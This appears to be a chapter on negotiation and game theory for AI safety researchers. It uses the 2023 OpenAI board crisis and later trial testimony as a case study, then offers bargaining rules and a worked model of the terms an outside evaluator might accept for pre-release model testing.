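OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but this gave it little leverage. OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that Altman was leaving because the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid" with it. The remaining directors were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders without shares: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

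Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged that the sale almost certainly would not go ahead without Altman.

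On 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire Altman. His conditions included the removal of the old board, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. D'Angelo stayed on, and OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the new board.

Altman had a much better alternative to a deal than the board did. Without a deal, he would have had a laboratory at Microsoft and most of his old staff, while the board might have been left with fewer than 70 employees. The board could decide whether Altman was chief executive, but it did not control the people, money and computing power that made the job important.

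The board had also not prepared others for its decision. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the board had acted quickly, without telling key stakeholders beforehand, fully investigating its concerns or letting Altman answer them. The review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A committee of the new board commissioned the review, which is a reason for caution about its judgment of Altman's conduct. But others made similar complaints about the process. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get a straight answer from the board, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*.

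More of the board's case came out in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Like the fair players in the climate experiment, he gave in because refusing risked losing everything. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

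Altman denied being dishonest and said he had not tried to deceive the board. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

In 2023 OpenAI's employees had to choose between supporting a chief executive they knew and supporting a board that hadn't explained its accusation against him. The board would have been in a stronger position if it had gathered evidence it could publish, spoken to Microsoft first and had its own sources of information inside the company. Smaller penalties, such as a formal warning with a deadline, would also have given it options short of dismissal.

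### Where should researchers work?

Safety researchers disagree about whether to work inside AI companies, criticise them from outside, speak more bluntly to the public and lawmakers, or try to gain power themselves.

People inside a company often see its risks first and can fix some of them directly. Critics reply that safety staff make a dangerous race look acceptable, because their presence reassures recruits, customers and governments. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related charge in a court filing quoted in Goldman (2025), *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. He called the company's charter, which promised to put safety first, "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people without restraining the company. He had a financial reason to stay quiet, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares, but by then he was working for a competitor,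 Anthropic. OpenAI responded that its mission would remain the same.

Those who stay answer that the race would continue without them, with less safety work. But if other people would build the models anyway, other people might also do the safety work, in which case a researcher makes a difference only by doing it better or by pressing for changes that a replacement wouldn't. Someone who stays can test this once a year by listing the releases that their work delayed, changed or stopped.

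Staff can also press for change together. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development because he thinks no one will stop alone, so survival depends on coordination. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's had signed. Both companies endorsed the statement. In November 2023, more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and got what they wanted within days. The 2026 statement included no such threat, so it is weaker evidence of what the signers would give up.

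Critics outside the companies can publish bad news without risking their jobs, but they learn less of it. They therefore depend on insiders for facts, and in return can say publicly what employees can't. An outsider who needs a company's permission to test its models is less free to criticise that company.

The July statement also divided people who want blunter public warnings from those who want broad support. Nate Soares called it "softpedaling" for saying that a better future was "not guaranteed" when, by his account, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz would also have preferred stronger wording, but thinks it would have lost important signatures.

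A mild statement can show that many people want the same policy, which helps when each is waiting for the others. But people with very different levels of concern can sign it, so a signature is weak evidence of how worried the signer is. Lawmakers who need to know that should hear from the signers individually. Softening a message can also make people suspect a hidden motive if they later notice what was left out.

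In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, warns that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its concerns for jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research and models secret. Outsiders find it hard to tell this from self-interest, so they resist. Ngo cites critical press campaigns and the movement for openly available AI as examples. He also expects that as AI becomes more important, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in. The OpenAI board's defeat in four days fits this prediction.

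Ngo recommends work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much power. He also recommends caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI. Above all, he advises against thinking that it is your job to ensure that things go well. That attitude leads people to try to control others, and the resistance this provokes makes them want more control.

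A commenter replied that American politics would polarise AI safety anyway once voters cared about it, so the choice is how much public attention is worth the division it brings. Ngo accepts that nobody can achieve anything without seeking some power, and that avoiding bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity itself. Still, he identifies a problem that safety advocates share with rising states. Even if they sincerely promise to use their power well, others can't be sure they will keep that promise later. They can make the promise more believable by accepting limits now, such as publishing their funding, putting outsiders on their boards and supporting rules that also bind their allies.

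### Practical rules

The following rules apply the earlier results to a researcher's dealings with a company, a laboratory or a funder.

In a long relationship, it is worth cooperating at first even if the other side probably won't reciprocate. Researchers should do the first project well and assume good faith. This rule fails when a single betrayal could do great damage, so it doesn't apply to signing a lifelong agreement or handing over a dangerous method.

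**It helps to decide your limits in advance.** Before joining, you might decide to leave if the company twice releases a model over the safety team's written objections, and tell a friend who will remind you. As in the ultimatum game, a policy of refusing unfair terms improves the offers you get only if the other side knows about it beforehand. But a company that knows exactly where your limit is may stop just short of it every time, as a player who defects every other round does against tit for two tats, so it helps to count smaller breaches too.

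**Researchers can limit exploitation by cooperating in small steps**, such as a three-month contract or a test of one model. The organisation then has less to gain from a single betrayal, so even a fairly impatient one has a reason to cooperate. But small steps give little protection against a company that may soon gain a decisive advantage, or one that needs only a single result from the researcher.

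**Researchers should respond to breaches promptly and in proportion.** A slow response makes betrayal more profitable. If a company misquotes a researcher's findings, the researcher should correct the record that week and hold back the next report until the company has corrected it too. Researchers should check the facts first, because a misread move can start a long conflict even between two cooperative players. Sometimes they won't be able to establish the facts. For example, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes.

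**Researchers should forgive once the other side has repaired the breach.** Forgiving ends the cycle of retaliation that tit for tat can cause. OpenAI's changes in May 2024 were a substantial repair, but the company kept non-disparagement agreements that bound both sides, and Vox reported that it had not promised to let every former employee sell shares. A reasonable response was to accept what it had fixed and keep asking for the rest. The rule fails against someone who repeatedly breaks agreements and apologises, so researchers should keep count of the breaches.

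**Researchers should get the terms in writing.** An organisation that expects to break a promise has more to lose by writing it down, and written terms prevent honest disagreements about what each side agreed. OpenAI publicly promised computing power for alignment, but the promise was too vague for outsiders to check. Written terms don't help if nobody can enforce them, and they do harm if they bind only the researcher. Researchers should also read the exit terms before accepting a job.

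**It helps to be able to leave.** Your bargaining position depends on what you would have without a deal. Savings, a professional reputation outside the company and skills that others need improve it, while shares that the company can cancel or stop you from selling weaken it. If leaving is your only response to exploitation, though, the company may replace you with someone who knows less.

Reputation deters betrayal much better when many future partners hear about the betrayal than when only the next one does, so former employees, evaluators and grant recipients can keep a shared record of the terms each organisation offered and whether it kept them. False accusations weaken the deterrent, so the record should contain dates and documents rather than impressions. Confidentiality agreements may prevent people from sharing even these, which is a reason to negotiate the agreements early.

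**Researchers should not lie.** The experiment by Boles and colleagues suggests that people who discover a lie are less willing to make a deal with the liar. Researchers have more to lose than most negotiators, because a safety warning is useful only if people believe it, and one exaggerated warning makes others easier to dismiss. They can be honest without revealing the lowest terms they would accept. If the other side gives nothing away, they should share information only as the other side does, or decline to answer.

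### An evaluator's choice

Suppose a company offers an outside evaluator access to a new model a month before release. In return, the company gets to decide whether the evaluator can publish anything.

This comparison assumes that 30% of new models have a serious flaw and that releasing a flawed model does 100 units of damage. With early access, the evaluator finds 80% of the flaws. If the company controls publication, it quietly fixes half of those before release. If it knows that the findings will become public, it fixes 90%. Without early access, the evaluator can test the model only after release and finds half of the flaws. By the time the company fixes them, half of the damage has already happened.

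| Evaluator's choice | Average damage per model |
|---|---|
| No evaluation at all | 30 |
| Refuse the offer and test after release | 22.5 |
| Accept the company's terms | 18 |
| Get early access and the right to publish | 8.4 |

With these numbers, accepting is better than refusing, which may explain why a conscientious evaluator would agree to such terms. But if the company fixes fewer than about 31% of the flaws in private, refusing is better, and an evaluator who has accepted can't tell anyone that the company is fixing so few.

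Accepting lowers the average damage by 4.5 compared with refusing, but it may also affect other companies. If another company that would have allowed publication now demands control as well, the damage from each of its models rises by 9.6. If both companies release models equally often, accepting does more harm than good when the chance of the other company making this demand is above about 47%.

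The evaluator could instead make a conditional counter-offer:

1. The evaluator gives its findings to the company first and waits 30 days before publishing, so that the company has time to fix any flaws.
2. The company can remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but not the conclusions. A named outsider settles disputes.
3. The evaluator can always say that it tested the model, what access it had and whether the company withheld any findings.
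4. The evaluator can warn a government body about a serious danger at once.
5. The company pays in advance whatever the results are, and the first agreement covers one model.

If the company's only alternative is to do without the evaluator, insisting on these terms is worthwhile when there is at least a 32% chance that the company will agree. The evaluator could also plan to accept the original offer if the company refuses, but the company will always refuse if it suspects this.

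If the company won't accept all the terms, the third matters most. With that term in place, a company that publishes only clean results would reveal a problem by staying silent, although the disclosure experiments suggest that many readers won't draw that conclusion unless someone points it out. An honest company would also lose little by accepting the term, so the company's response is evidence of its motives. Suppose the evaluator thinks the company is equally likely to want real scrutiny or only the appearance of it, and that companies that want real scrutiny would reject the term 10% of the time, while the others would reject it 70% of the time. A rejection then raises the probability that the company wants only the appearance of scrutiny from 50% to about 88%.

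At that point the evaluator should usually refuse, test the model after release and explain publicly why it had no early access. It might make an exception for a model so dangerous that finding a flaw before release matters more than any precedent. Even then, the evaluator should accept for that model only, and should not let the company advertise an evaluation whose results it can hide.

### Do these rules damage good partnerships?

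A researcher who arrives with written limits and an exit plan may seem to expect betrayal. A trustworthy organisation may take offence, and both sides may start keeping track of favours instead of working together. Some of the earlier evidence supports this concern. People cooperated less when they compared earnings, and warmer negotiating agents reached more deals.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on who the partner might be. With the usual payoffs and d = 0.9, we can compare a researcher who always cooperates with one who plays tit for tat and checks what the partner has done. Suppose checking lowers the researcher's score by 0.1 points a round and drives away 5% of good partners before they start. With a good partner, the researcher who checks averages 27.6 points instead of 30. With a constant defector, they get 8 instead of 0, so checking is worthwhile only if there is at least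 a 23% chance of meeting such a partner. But a patient, selfish partner would exploit someone who never checks and cooperate with someone who does. With this partner, checking raises the researcher's total from 0 to 29, so it is worthwhile if the chance of meeting one is above about 8%.

The objection is therefore right about small projects with people you have good reason to trust, but much weaker when the partner is a large company whose managers, owners and incentives may change. Sutskever and Altman had worked together for years before their dispute, and many OpenAI employees joined because they believed in its mission.

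Researchers can also make protective terms less offensive. If an evaluator publishes one set of terms and uses it with every company, no company has to read them as an accusation. The evaluator can also accept matching obligations, such as penalties for leaking secrets. As a partnership develops a good record, both sides can check less often. But the contract should keep the right to publish and the right to leave, because they matter most if the company stops needing the researcher's goodwill.
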